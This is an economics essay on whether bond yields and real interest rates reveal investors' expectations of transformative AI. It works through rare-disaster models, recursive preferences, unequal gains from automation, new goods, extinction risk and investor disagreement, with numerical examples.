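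The first row is no longer hard to believe, because an ordinary thirty-year rate slightly below zero is about what the United States had in early 2022. Bond prices in late 2026 are therefore consistent with investors holding the beliefs Chow and colleagues took from Cotra, but don't show that they do. The third row remains implausible. Investors as a group can't be expecting AI to bring either extinction or immediate growth of 30 percent on that timeline, unless something else is pushing real rates down enormously.

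The last row shows why one should look at more than one maturity. "Soon or never" easily fits the current thirty-year yield, but it would raise the ten-year yield by about four percentage points more than the thirty-year yield, and both were close to 3 percent when last measured, although in different months. If investors held this belief, something would have to make ten-year bonds unusually attractive compared with thirty-year ones. The belief would be easier to reconcile with the ten-year yield if consumption grew only after a delay, since a boom that starts in the 2040s would hardly affect that yield.

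Chow and colleagues also used past data to turn yields into growth forecasts, while warning that this took the data "far too seriously". On their fitted line, the American ten-year yield of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 predicted average growth of 2.6 percent over the next decade, and Britain's yield of −0.2 percent predicted 0.7 percent. Extending the line to a yield of 2.95 percent gives growth of about 4 percent, which would be very fast for the United States but far below 30 percent.

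Most observers explain the rise in real yields without mentioning a transformation. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) showed in September that most of the increase in ten-year Treasury yields since late February was in real rates rather than expected inflation. Enna attributes the rise in real yields during 2026 mainly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran and to growing borrowing by governments and companies. A Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets may be adjusting to the latest increases in planned AI spending, and quoted a Barclays study in which higher productivity and heavy investment raise the neutral real interest rate.

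These influences mixed in November 2026. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63 percent on November 6 to 2.92 percent on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Over the month, the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked ten-year yields narrowed from 2.36 to 2.15 percentage points. A report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), attributed the narrowing to cheaper oil, a sell-off in AI-related shares and central banks' greater willingness to tighten policy.

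Andrews and Farboodi offer a way to test whether a higher chance of transformation explains a change in bond yields. If a transformation would make money worthless, it would wipe out the value of all payments due after it. A higher chance of it therefore lowers the prices of any two payments due on the same later date in the same proportion. Yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity should then rise by about the same amount. In November the gap between these yields narrowed by 0.2 of a point, so a higher chance of transformation cannot be the whole explanation, though the test can't rule out that the chance rose alongside other changes.

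Other evidence suggests higher expectations of growth than bond yields do. Andrews and Farboodi describe work by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter (2026) in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*. This work infers expectations from how much the large American technology companies are investing in AI. Combined with the industry's own forecasts, this spending implies fast but very uncertain GDP growth. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth. Thirty-year real yields averaged 2.62 percent that month. They have risen since, but by much less than the 2023 model would require if bond investors came to share the shortest timelines.

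## A chance of abundance and a chance of a disaster people survive

A war or a depression can leave most people alive but much poorer. If their bonds still pay, every unit they saved is worth more to them than in an ordinary year. The prospect of such a disaster therefore makes people want to save more, which lowers the required interest rate.

With log utility, time preference of 1 percent and ordinary growth of 1.8 percent, the interest rate is 2.8 percent. Adding a 10 percent chance that consumption next year will be half of today's lowers the rate to −6.8 percent. An extra unit of consumption in that disaster would be worth twice what it is worth today, so expected marginal utility next year is 0.9/1.018 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.084 times today's, and the rate is 1.01/1.084 − 1. With γ = 2, the extra unit would be worth four times as much as today, and the rate is −20.4 percent.

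A chance of abundance can raise the interest rate only up to a ceiling, but there is no such limit on how far a chance of disaster can lower it. If consumption in the disaster fell to a tenth of today's level instead of half, the required rate under log utility would be −46 percent.

### Models of rare disasters

Economists first added disasters to these models to explain stock returns. In 1985, Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott reported that American shares had returned about 7 percent a year after inflation from 1889 to 1978, while safe short-term loans had returned only 0.8 percent. Shares should return more because they tend to do badly when people are poor, but American consumption varied so little from year to year that the standard model could explain a gap of at most about 0.4 percentage points. The unexplained gap became known as the equity premium puzzle.

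Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, proposed that investors had been worried about a crash that never came, or never came in full. He added a rare third state to Mehra and Prescott's good and bad years. In one version, output falls to half its normal level and then resumes growing from there. With γ = 5.3 and a crash probability of 0.3 percent a year, the model gives a safe return of 0.9 percent and an equity premium of 6.2 points, both close to the data. At that value of γ, halving consumption makes an extra unit 39 times as valuable, so a 0.3 percent chance of a crash adds about 12 percent to expected marginal utility. Without the crash, the same parameters would give a safe rate of roughly 12 percent.

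If a crash cuts consumption by only a quarter, Rietz needs a higher γ, about 9, and a crash probability above 1 percent to match the data.

Many economists thought Rietz had assumed disasters worse or more frequent than any in the historical record. Barro (2006) examined that record for 35 countries in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*. He found 60 episodes in which GDP per person fell by at least 15 percent, a probability of 1.7 percent per country per year. Most of them happened during the world wars and the Great Depression. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent. Barro left out five postwar slumps because most of them reflected cuts in military spending, not a fall in household consumption.

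For a bond that always pays, Barro's model implies approximately

r = ρ + γg − γ²σ²/2 − p(E[(1−b)^(−γ)] − 1),

where p is the yearly probability of disaster, b is the fraction of consumption lost, and σ is the standard deviation of growth in normal years. Barro uses γ = 4, time preference of 3 percent, growth of 2.5 percent and σ of 2 percent. The first three terms come to 12.7 percent, far above any safe rate in the data. Disasters subtract about 11.5 points, leaving 1.2 percent.

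With γ = 4, the ten worst of Barro's sixty episodes account for about two thirds of expected marginal utility in a disaster. A fall of 15 percent roughly doubles marginal utility, while a fall of 64 percent, which Germany and Greece suffered in the 1940s, multiplies it by 60. The curvature of utility matters just as much. With log utility, the same sixty episodes would lower the safe rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

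In earlier examples, people could escape a negative interest rate by investing or storing goods. That is harder when the disaster also destroys what they have built. In a second version of Barro's model, people can invest freely, but a disaster destroys part of the capital stock. The safe rate then stays below the return on capital, by about 6 percentage points when γ = 4, because only the bond is sure to pay in full.

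### When the government may default

Governments don't always pay in full after a disaster. In the simple example, with a 10 percent chance of halved consumption, the promised rate must be −6.8 percent if bonds would pay in full in the disaster, 2.6 percent if they would pay half, and 14.2 percent if they would pay nothing. The last rate is the same as for a 10 percent chance of extinction or of boundless abundance.

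Barro found that the return on government debt depends heavily on the kind of disaster. During the Great Depression, short-term government debt returned an average of 7.5 percent a year after inflation, while shares lost 15 percent. In the countries with data for the Second World War, government debt lost 18 percent a year, somewhat more than shares did. Few of these governments openly refused to pay. Most of the losses came from inflation, which reduced the value of the money bondholders received.

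Barro judges that 25 of the 60 disasters brought some form of default, so he sets the probability of default in a disaster at 40 percent, and he assumes that bondholders lose the same fraction as the economy. The promised rate then rises from 1.2 to 3.7 percent. Even if every disaster brought a default of this size, the rate would be about 7.5 percent, well below the 12.7 percent without disasters. With γ = 4, people who have lost half their consumption value an extra unit sixteen times as much, so a bond that pays half is still worth eight times as much to them as a full payment in a normal year. Under log utility, the smaller payment and the higher marginal utility cancel exactly, so the danger of disaster does not affect the promised rate.

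An inflation-linked bond such as a TIPS would have protected its holder from most of these losses, provided the government honoured the link. Fear of a disaster should therefore lower TIPS yields more than ordinary bond yields.

### Do rates fall when people fear disaster?

Mehra and Prescott rejected Rietz's solution in their reply, *The equity risk premium* (1988). One of their objections, which Barro quotes, is that the safe rate should move with the probability of disaster. If people feared another depression just after the Second World War and gradually stopped fearing it, real rates should have risen, but they did not. Rates also did not follow the danger of nuclear war.

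Barro replies that nuclear war would probably lead to default as well as poverty, so more fear of it could raise or lower interest rates. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since one has to know what investors expect to happen to bonds in each kind of disaster.

Barro sees better evidence in America's conventional wars. By his estimates, expected real short-term rates were −6.6 percent in 1864, −5.7 percent in 1918 and −6.8 percent in 1942, although most models predict that a burst of military spending will raise them. He suggests that rates were low because war made people think further disasters more likely. But his estimates of expected inflation come from a forecast based on past inflation, the method Chow and colleagues criticise, and price controls, rationing and patriotic saving may also have contributed to the low rates. Real rates did not fall much in the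 early years of the Vietnam War.

The yield on ten-year TIPS, which gives a real interest rate without an inflation forecast, averaged 3.8 percent from 1997 to August 2001 and 2.2 percent from October 2001 to August 2005. Barro links the drop to the September 11 attacks and the wars that followed. But he acknowledges that the yield had already fallen from 4.2 to 3.3 percent between May 2000 and August 2001, after the internet boom ended.

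### Abundance and disaster together

Suppose investors see a 5 percent chance of boundless abundance and a 5 percent chance of halved consumption. With log utility, the abundant state adds nothing to expected marginal utility and the poor state adds 0.05 × 2. Including the ordinary state, the total is 0.984. The required rate is then 2.6 percent, almost the same as the ordinary 2.8 percent, even though these investors see a one in ten chance that next year will be very different from this one. With γ = 2, the same beliefs give a rate of −5.5 percent, compared with 4.7 percent when neither outcome is possible.

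To find the point at which the two effects cancel, let a be the chance of abundance so great that extra consumption is worth nothing, and d the chance that consumption is half its ordinary level. As a multiple of its ordinary value, expected marginal utility is

(1 − a − d) + d × 2^γ.

This equals 1, leaving the interest rate unchanged, when

a = (2^γ − 1) × d.

For the two chances to offset each other, the chance of abundance must equal the chance of halving with log utility, and be three times as large with γ = 2. The exact ratios in the examples are 1.04 and 3.15, because consumption falls to half of today's level rather than half of next year's ordinary level. If consumption falls by a different fraction b, (1−b)^(−γ) replaces 2^γ.

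| Consumption lost in the disaster | Break-even ratio, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 75% | 3 | 15 | 255 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 | 9,999 |

Barro leaves good surprises out of his model because they change marginal utility less than bad surprises of the same size. With γ = 4, an unexpected 29 percent rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by 64 percent, while a 29 percent fall raises it by almost 300 percent.

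A low interest rate is therefore compatible with a strong belief in radical change. Under log utility, someone who sees a 20 percent chance of boundless abundance next year and a 19.3 percent chance of halved consumption requires an interest rate of 2.8 percent, the same as someone who thinks neither is possible. The rate would be the same if any part of the 20 percent were a chance of extinction instead. As we saw earlier, a rise in the rate implies a minimum probability of transformation if nothing else has changed, but a low rate implies a maximum only if we also know how much investors fear a disaster that they and their bonds would survive.

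This argument is weaker for long bonds and early arrival dates, at least when utility has low curvature. In the 2023 calibration by Chow and colleagues, the prospect of AI cuts expected marginal utility thirty years ahead to 42 percent of its ordinary value and raises the thirty-year rate from 2.8 to 5.8 percent. Even if consumption were half its ordinary level in every future where AI has not arrived, the rate would still be 3.7 percent. Canceling the effect would take something worse, such as a 6.5 percent chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its ordinary level. A saver with log utility who accepts those arrival dates and is content with an ordinary yield must therefore fear something close to economic collapse.

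### Separating risk from time

In the basic model, γ measures both the dislike of risk and the dislike of uneven consumption over time, but there is no obvious reason the two should go together. A person might happily live frugally now and lavishly later while refusing every gamble.

Disaster models give economists a practical reason to separate people's aversion to risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. In Barro's model, greater danger makes people so eager to save that they bid up shares as well as bonds. When the yearly disaster probability rises from 1.7 to 2.5 percent, the ratio of share prices to earnings nearly doubles. A similar problem arises in a model by Barro, Nakamura and colleagues, where disasters unfold over time and about half of the initial loss of consumption is later recovered. With ordinary preferences, which link the two attitudes, share prices surge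 as a disaster begins, whereas in reality they fall.

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed recursive preferences, which have separate parameters for risk aversion, γ, and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. People first convert next year's uncertain consumption into a certainty equivalent, the sure amount they would like just as much, which depends on γ. They then weigh that amount against today's consumption according to ψ. If ψ = 1/γ, the preferences reduce to those of the basic model. Barro, Nakamura and colleagues use ψ = 2 and obtain a sizeable equity premium in normal times with only modest risk aversion.

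Risk aversion plays no part in the Ramsey rule for known growth, but under uncertainty both parameters matter. The formula is simplest when ψ = 1. Writing x for next year's consumption divided by today's, and assuming that any jump or fall is permanent, it is

1 + r = (1+ρ) × E[x^(1−γ)] / E[x^(−γ)].

The table applies it to a person with risk aversion of 2, alongside the two versions of the basic model.

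| Belief about next year | Log utility (γ = 1, ψ = 1) | Basic model (γ = 2, ψ = 0.5) | Recursive (γ = 2, ψ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth only | 2.8% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| 10% chance of boundless abundance | 14.2% | 16.3% | 2.8% |
| 10% chance of halved consumption | −6.8% | −20.4% | −13.7% |
| 5% chance of each | 2.6% | −5.5% | −7.0% |

In the last column, the chance of abundance has no effect because the bond gains as much value in the ordinary state as it loses in the abundant one. In the basic model, the value of an extra unit in the ordinary state depends only on consumption in that state, but with recursive preferences it also depends on what else might have happened. Someone who could have become boundlessly rich but did not is disappointed, and if they are averse to risk, they value a payment in the ordinary state more highly as a result.

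The result also holds when the abundance is finite. With a 50 percent chance of thirtyfold consumption, this person would require an interest rate of only 6.2 percent, compared with 99 percent under log utility. If ψ is 2 and γ is 4, a 10 percent chance of boundless abundance lowers the rate from 1.9 to 0.1 percent.

This seriously qualifies the case for reading beliefs about AI from interest rates. With recursive preferences, extinction risk has the same effect as before, as Chow and colleagues point out, but a chance of sudden abundance can have a much smaller effect than in the basic model, or even the opposite one. How much this matters depends on ψ, and economists disagree about its value. The estimate from mortgage borrowers is 0.1, while the disaster model uses 2, twenty times as much. With ψ = 0.5 and γ = 4, the chance of abundance still raises the rate, but by 3.7 points instead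 of more than 11.

### A disaster model for AI

In *Hedging the Singularity*, the same event raises total consumption and lowers the household's. Chen's model has a household that trades shares on the public market, and a group of AI owners whose private stakes the household can't buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", which raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share of it. The household then consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it otherwise would. With γ = 4, an extra unit of consumption is worth 3.2 times as much to it as in ordinary times.

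The household's marginal utility determines prices because the household is the one trading. In a singularity, the dividends of public AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by only a fifth. AI shares therefore pay most when the household is poor, so it buys them as partial insurance and bids up their price. If a singularity has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If one in five singularities causes extinction, the ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because the insurance has no value in a singularity that kills the household.

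The paper focuses on share prices, but its Euler equation also gives a safe interest rate. Without any chance of a singularity, that rate is 12.8 percent. This is unrealistically high for the same reason as in Barro's model without disasters, so only changes in the rate are informative. A 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity lowers the rate to 10.4 percent. If the household kept its share of total consumption, the same chance would raise it to 13.7 percent. With a 25 percent loss and γ = 4, the break-even formula implies that more than two thirds of singularities would have to cause extinction before the chance of one raised the interest rate.

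Government policy can also reverse the effect. Chen considers a larger singularity that multiplies total consumption by ten but leaves the household with half of what it had. A half-percent yearly chance of this, with no risk of extinction, lowers the safe rate from 12.8 to 4.9 percent. Suppose the government then taxed away 30 percent of the AI owners' consumption and passed it on to the household, wasting more than a quarter of the money. The household would consume three and a half times as much as before the singularity, and the same half-percent chance would raise the safe rate from 12.8 to 13.3 percent.

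## Growth that leaves bondholders' marginal utility high

In Chen's model, total consumption rises by half, yet the household that sets share prices ends up poorer. The earlier formula for a chance of abundance, 1 + r = (1+r0)/(1 − p(1−m)), allows for such cases. Here p is the probability of the transformed state, and m is the ratio of bond traders' marginal utility in that state to its ordinary value. When everyone became thirty times richer, m was close to zero. But m may stay near 1 even when output rises sharply, because the gains go to others or because money has new uses. The required rate then stays close to r0. If m is above 1, the prospect of a transformation lowers the rate below r0.

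### Unequal gains

Suppose workers and company owners have log utility and β = 1, and each group consumes 50 of today's 100 units. There is a 10 percent chance that machines take over much of the work next year. Total consumption would then rise to 150, but workers' consumption would fall to 25 while owners' rose to 125. If machines don't take over, each group still consumes 50.

For workers, expected marginal utility next year is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 times today's, so they would accept a return as low as −9.1 percent on a safe bond. For owners, it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 times today's, so they would require at least 6.4 percent. The market rate depends on what the two groups can trade.

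| What people can trade | Required rate |
|---|---|
| Shares and safe loans | 3.4% |
| Safe loans only | −1.3% |
| Safe loans only, and owners cannot borrow | −9.1% |

If workers can buy shares in the companies that would gain from automation, they insure themselves. Everyone's consumption then rises and falls in proportion to total consumption, and the interest rate is 3.4 percent, the same as if the gains were shared equally. If workers can only lend, they lend owners about 1.9 units today. Owners don't borrow more against the possible boom because they would have to repay even if it never happened.

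The rate falls in this example because automation is uncertain and workers can't buy shares in it. Inequality alone does not lower the rate. If automation were certain, loans would be enough, and the rate would be 50 percent however the gains were divided.

### Workers who can only save safely

Caleb Maresca's second paper on the subject, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, relies on a similar exclusion. In its model, some people can own risky assets, while others live on their wages and can save only in safe ones. AI that can automate most labour threatens those wages. Wage earners respond by saving more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power," according to a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Their extra savings push down the safe interest rate, while shareholders bear the risk of the transformation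 and require a high return for it.

Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year in the baseline calibration, but the safe rate falls to near zero. With log utility and time preference of 1 percent, the Ramsey rule would give a safe rate of 12 percent. The equity premium rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Yields fall at every maturity, but only slightly, even if companies adopt AI quickly. Bond yields could therefore look much the same whether everyone or no one expects this transformation.

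The most important assumption is that bondholders cannot buy shares. Chen's household can also buy AI shares as insurance, so it depends less on safe bonds. Many real workers own shares through pension funds. Those who own none often have little in bonds or bank deposits either, which limits how much their fears can move the interest rate.

The result also requires that owners not borrow at an interest rate close to zero to buy more shares, which return over 20 percent on average. By the standard approximation, an investor with log utility and all their wealth in shares would want to do this unless the return had a standard deviation of at least about 45 percentage points a year. With γ = 4, the threshold falls to about 22 points. So either shares must be very risky, owners must be very averse to risk, or lenders must be unwilling to lend to them.

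Government transfers would weaken the effect. If a tax on owners in the example kept workers' consumption at 50 after automation, the rate on safe loans would be 2.6 percent instead of −1.3 percent. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin described the theoretical ideal as taxing those who gain from AI, without too much waste, and redistributing until marginal utilities are equal, but he had no clear picture of how to do this in practice. Savers who expected even a rough version of this policy would have less reason to fear automation.

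### The wealthy as savers

Wealthy owners affect asset prices more than workers do, and they too prefer smooth consumption. If they expect to become much richer, they will want to sell bonds or borrow. Suppose owners already consume 80 of the 100 units, and automation would cut workers' consumption from 20 to 10. If only safe loans are available, the required interest rate is 1.8 percent. The rate becomes positive once owners' share of consumption exceeds roughly 60 percent, but it stays below the 3.4 percent that equal sharing would give.

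I find this reply fairly strong when the owners can count on their gains.

 

The reply is weaker if they can't. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline* models an economy in which capital ownership becomes concentrated in a shrinking class of stockholders. Their leverage rises and their consumption becomes more volatile, which gives them a precautionary reason to hold safe assets. Real rates fall as inequality rises, even though the stockholders are the rich. The model is meant to explain the past decline in American real rates, not the effects of AI.

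The wealthy may also want wealth for its own sake. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble*, gives capitalists the utility function log c + θW, where W is their wealth and θ is how much they value owning it. Workers in this model hold no assets. The Euler equation for capitalists, in continuous time, is

r = ρ + (growth of consumption) − θc.

The last term is new. As capitalists consume more, the marginal utility of consumption falls, but the marginal utility of wealth stays at θ. Saving therefore becomes more attractive to them as they get richer. When consumption has stopped growing, the equation and the capitalists' budget together give

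r = ρ/(1+θW).

If ρ is 4 percent and θW is 1, the rate is 2 percent. If wealth then triples, the rate falls to 1 percent, and capitalists consume only 50 percent more.

AI capital in this economy does work that people used to do, so income shifts from workers to capitalists. The capitalists' saving lowers the interest rate, which makes it worthwhile to hold more capital. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital. Investors who price shares correctly will not move the economy from the low level to the high one, but overoptimistic investors can. They overestimate the return on capital and bid up share prices, so firms invest heavily. The interest rate rises during this boom. If firms install enough capital before investors discover their mistake, the economy stays rich and the rate settles below where it began. If investors discover it too soon, share prices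 crash and the economy returns to the low level.

Wages never fall below their starting level on either path. They end up higher if the boom succeeds, although workers' share of income is lower, and return to their starting level if it fails. So fear among workers isn't necessary for a low interest rate. Caballero regards the falls in long-term Treasury yields around AI model releases as consistent with the low rate at the end of the boom.

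The numbers in Caballero's figures are illustrative, and the result depends on θ. If θ is zero, the long-run rate is ρ at any level of capital, and the economy generally has only one steady state. Growth also stops at both levels of capital, so the comparison leaves out how lasting growth affects the interest rate, the main effect in the Ramsey rule.

Research on past saving gives the mechanism some support. Harvard Magazine reported that the economist Ludwig Straub and his colleagues found that the rich put much of their saving into shares of non-financial companies. Those companies put some of their cash into government bonds, which lowers the cost of borrowing. The rich can therefore push down bond yields without buying many bonds themselves.

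Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. Workers spend a large share of what they earn, so automation that shifts income away from them can weaken demand and lower the natural rate, the real interest rate at which demand matches what the economy can produce. A widely read essay by Citrini in February 2026 went much further and imagined output rising while spending collapsed. Halperin disagreed because someone receives the income from everything the economy sells. Demand can still weaken if the recipients would rather save, and the interest rate then has to fall until they spend the income or someone else borrows and invests it.

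### A contest for wealth

Maresca's earlier model, from 2025, gives the opposite result. When AI arrives, it takes over all human labour, and the wages go to whoever controls the machines. A household's share of this AI labour is proportional to its capital raised to the power λ. With λ = 0, every household gets an equal share. With λ = 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour. The total amount of labour is fixed, so a household can get more only if others get less. AI's arrival also raises productivity growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year.

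A smaller example shows what the contest does without any growth. Each household has 150 units now, will earn 50 next year, and can store goods without loss. With log utility and β = 1, it stores 50 units and consumes 100 each year, and the interest rate is zero. Now suppose that machines have a 10 percent chance of taking everyone's job next year, and that the lost wages would go to households in proportion to the goods they have stored. Each stored unit then returns one unit plus a 10 percent chance of another 0.92 units.

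Households respond by storing 54.4 units. They consume 95.6 this year and will consume 104.4 next year, so the Euler equation gives an interest rate of 104.4/95.6 − 1, or 9.2 percent. Stored goods still earn nothing by themselves, but anyone who could borrow at less than 9.2 percent would do so to store more and win a larger share. All households store the same amount, so nobody's share grows. They have only moved consumption from this year to next, when they value it less.

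In the full model, capital has its own Euler equation:

u'(c0) = βE[(1+r_k)u'(c1)] + pλQ/k.

Here r_k is the return on capital, k is the household's capital, p is the chance that AI arrives next year, and Q is the discounted utility value of the wages that AI labour would earn from then on. The second term is the strategic value of capital. Bonds have no such value, so they follow the usual Euler equation and have to pay more interest than capital earns in production. As households accumulate capital, r_k falls, but the bond rate stays high because households are consuming much less now than they expect to consume later.

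Maresca calculates rates using two sets of arrival dates, one based on Cotra's forecasts and one on Metaculus, which gives more weight to the near future.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

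Introducing the contest has a much larger effect than intensifying it. The one-year rate responds most, because the contest matters from the first year in which AI might arrive, while growth takes time to make people rich. Households at first save around 80 percent of output when λ = 1, but run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years when λ = 0.

Maresca calls these predictions extreme, including the one that a country would save 80 percent of its output. Borrowing limits would reduce them, and so would including many people who had never thought about AI. The model also fixes the arrival dates in advance, so extra saving does nothing to hasten AI. If saving pays for data centres that bring the technology forward, the race is less wasteful than it appears in the model.

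The high interest rate depends on the assumption that only capital counts in the contest for control of AI. If control went to whoever was richest by any measure, bonds would count too. In the small example, lending a unit would then win the same share of the lost wages as storing it, so households would still save 54.4 units but would lend at zero interest. The contest would no longer raise the interest rate above the return on capital, and in an economy where that return falls as capital accumulates, it would push both down. The same difference explains why a desire for wealth can lower rates in Caballero's economy and raise them in Maresca's.

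So the decision to sell depends heavily on how a bondholder sees the contest. Those who think influence over AI will depend on owning chips and companies should want to sell bonds to buy them, while those who expect any kind of wealth to be enough have no reason to sell. According to Blockworks, Maresca says his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

### New goods

Even if everyone shares in the growth, an extra dollar may stay valuable because there are better things to spend it on. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents this argument by Nicholas Decker. Growth that gives people more of the goods they already have makes an extra dollar less useful, but growth that brings better goods can make it more useful. The economists Paul Scanlon and Philip Trammell have also studied how new products affect marginal utility.

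Suppose a person spreads consumption C equally over N kinds of goods and gets log utility from each. Total utility is N log(C/N), so marginal utility is N/C. If consumption grows thirtyfold and the number of kinds stays the same, marginal utility falls to a thirtieth of its original level. If the number of kinds also grows thirtyfold, marginal utility does not change.

In the earlier example with a 10 percent chance of thirtyfold consumption, this changes one term of the Euler equation:

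1 + r = 1.01 / (0.9/1.018 + 0.1 × N/30),

where N is now the number of kinds in the transformed state compared with today. If N is 1, the rate is 13.8 percent, as before. With ten times as many kinds, it is still 10.1 percent. With thirty times as many, it is 2.6 percent, slightly below the rate without any chance of transformation, and with sixty times as many it is −6.8 percent. New goods therefore have to multiply the value of money many times over before they cancel the effect of abundance. The higher the curvature of utility, the harder this is. If γ is 2, thirtyfold consumption lowers marginal utility to a nine-hundredth, so new goods would have to make money 900 times as useful.

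Timing also matters, because new goods give people a reason to wait only if they appear later. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) imagines remarkable new products going on sale while AI is still improving rapidly. People would buy them at once, especially if they knew that later abundance would make each additional purchase worth less. Goods that are already available raise u'(c0) in the Euler equation, which raises the interest rate.

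Historical data on growth and interest rates already include the effect of new goods, since past growth brought electricity, cars and antibiotics. If new goods had always kept marginal utility from falling, faster expected growth would not have raised real rates. The slopes in Chow and colleagues' regressions are positive but mostly below 1, which is consistent with new goods slowing the fall in marginal utility without stopping it. A transformation could still be different, because a technology that did the work of every scientist might invent new goods faster than it increased the supply of existing ones.

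### Relative consumption and longer lives

Caring about one's consumption relative to other people's doesn't necessarily keep marginal utility high in a boom. Suppose people care about the ratio of their own consumption to the average. When everyone is thirty times richer, an extra unit raises that ratio by only a thirtieth as much as it does today. Similarly, an extra thousand dollars helps less in bidding for one of a fixed number of seaside houses when all the other bidders are rich. With log utility, this comparison has no effect on the required rate, because log(c/average) is log c minus a term the person can't control. With γ = 2, the comparison lowers the rate in the thirtyfold example from 16.3 to 13.8 percent.

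The result changes if people care about the number of units separating their consumption from the average. An extra unit then widens the gap by one unit however rich everyone is. If the boom raises everyone's consumption equally, marginal utility stays the same, and the required rate is just time preference, 1 percent in the example. Concern for relative consumption can therefore remove the effect of growth entirely, but only if people still value a one-unit gap as much when it is a tiny fraction of what they consume.

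Longer lives could give people more reason to save. A person who has 3,000 units to last 30 years can consume 100 a year. If medicine adds 30 years of life but no income, the same 3,000 units provide only 50 a year, and with log utility an extra unit is worth twice as much. But this effect is small compared with that of thirtyfold growth, which would leave even the longer-lived person far richer each year.

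The treatments could matter more than the extra years of retirement. By Jones's figures, a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption, or about $250,000. Suppose that after the transformation anyone could buy as many healthy years as they liked at that price. People would spend all their extra income on living longer, and a dollar would be worth as much to them as it is today. With a 10 percent chance of this, the required rate is 2.6 percent. If a year of life cost ten times as much, people with thirty times today's income would consume about 7.5 times as much as today and spend the rest on treatment. Marginal utility would fall to 13 percent of today's, and the required rate would be 12.5 percent.

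Life extension keeps the interest rate low only if it is sold at a moderate price and people always want more of it. If the treatments were cheap and limited, everyone would buy them and still have plenty of money left over. If they were free, they would make people much better off without making an extra dollar more useful.

### Extinction still counts

In the Euler equation, new goods, status and longer lives raise the value of money only in futures where people survive. Extinction still contributes zero because nobody would be alive to use the money.

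*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish 2023) presents a calibration in which the prospect of AI raises the thirty-year rate by about three percentage points. It uses a 63 percent chance that AI arrives and a 15 percent chance of extinction if it does. If new goods instead kept marginal utility at its ordinary level in every future where people survived, the rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, because the probability of being alive to use the money would be 1 − 0.63 × 0.15, or about 0.905. With a 50 percent chance of extinction on arrival, the rate would rise by 1.3 points.

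## Investors who disagree about what is coming

The examples so far assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but real investors don't. Some expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, and many have never estimated how likely that is. Even if the investors who expect a transformation are right, they may be too few to move the interest rate.

### A minority that expects abundance

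Suppose investors have log utility and a time preference of 1 percent. Total consumption is 100 units this year and will be 101.8 next year if the future is ordinary. A minority of investors, who account for a tenth of consumption, see a 50 percent chance that everyone will be boundlessly rich next year. The majority think this is impossible. On their own, the majority would require an interest rate of 2.8 percent, and the minority would require about 106 percent.

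| What the minority can borrow | Interest rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% |
| Up to a tenth of its yearly consumption | 5.2% |
| As much as it likes | 9.9% |

With no borrowing limit, the minority borrows 2.9 units and spends them at once. If it accounted for only 1 percent of all consumption, the interest rate would be 3.5 percent. So believers move the rate roughly in proportion to how much they consume, provided someone will lend to them.

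If the year turns out to be ordinary, the minority has to repay and consumes only 7.0 units instead of 10.2. It therefore has less influence on next year's interest rate, even if its beliefs were reasonable. *Heterogeneous Expectations and Bond Markets* (Xiong and Yan, 2010) models two groups of investors with different expectations who bet against each other, so that wealth keeps shifting between them. In this model, even modest disagreement helps explain why bond yields fluctuate so much. Yields can change without anyone changing their mind, because one group may have become richer.

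### The case for betting against bonds

According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to make money systematically by trading on it. From this, Chow and colleagues argued that either interest rates are about right and a transformation is probably not close, or rates are too low and anyone who sees this can profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that yields will rise.

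The usual way to bet against a bond is to short it, which means borrowing the bond, selling it and buying it back later, ideally at a lower price. Chow and colleagues gave the example of a long-term TIPS fund with a duration of 20 years, which means that its price falls by about 20 percent when yields rise by one percentage point. If yields rose by 3 points, the fund would lose about 60 percent of its value, and the short seller would gain that much.

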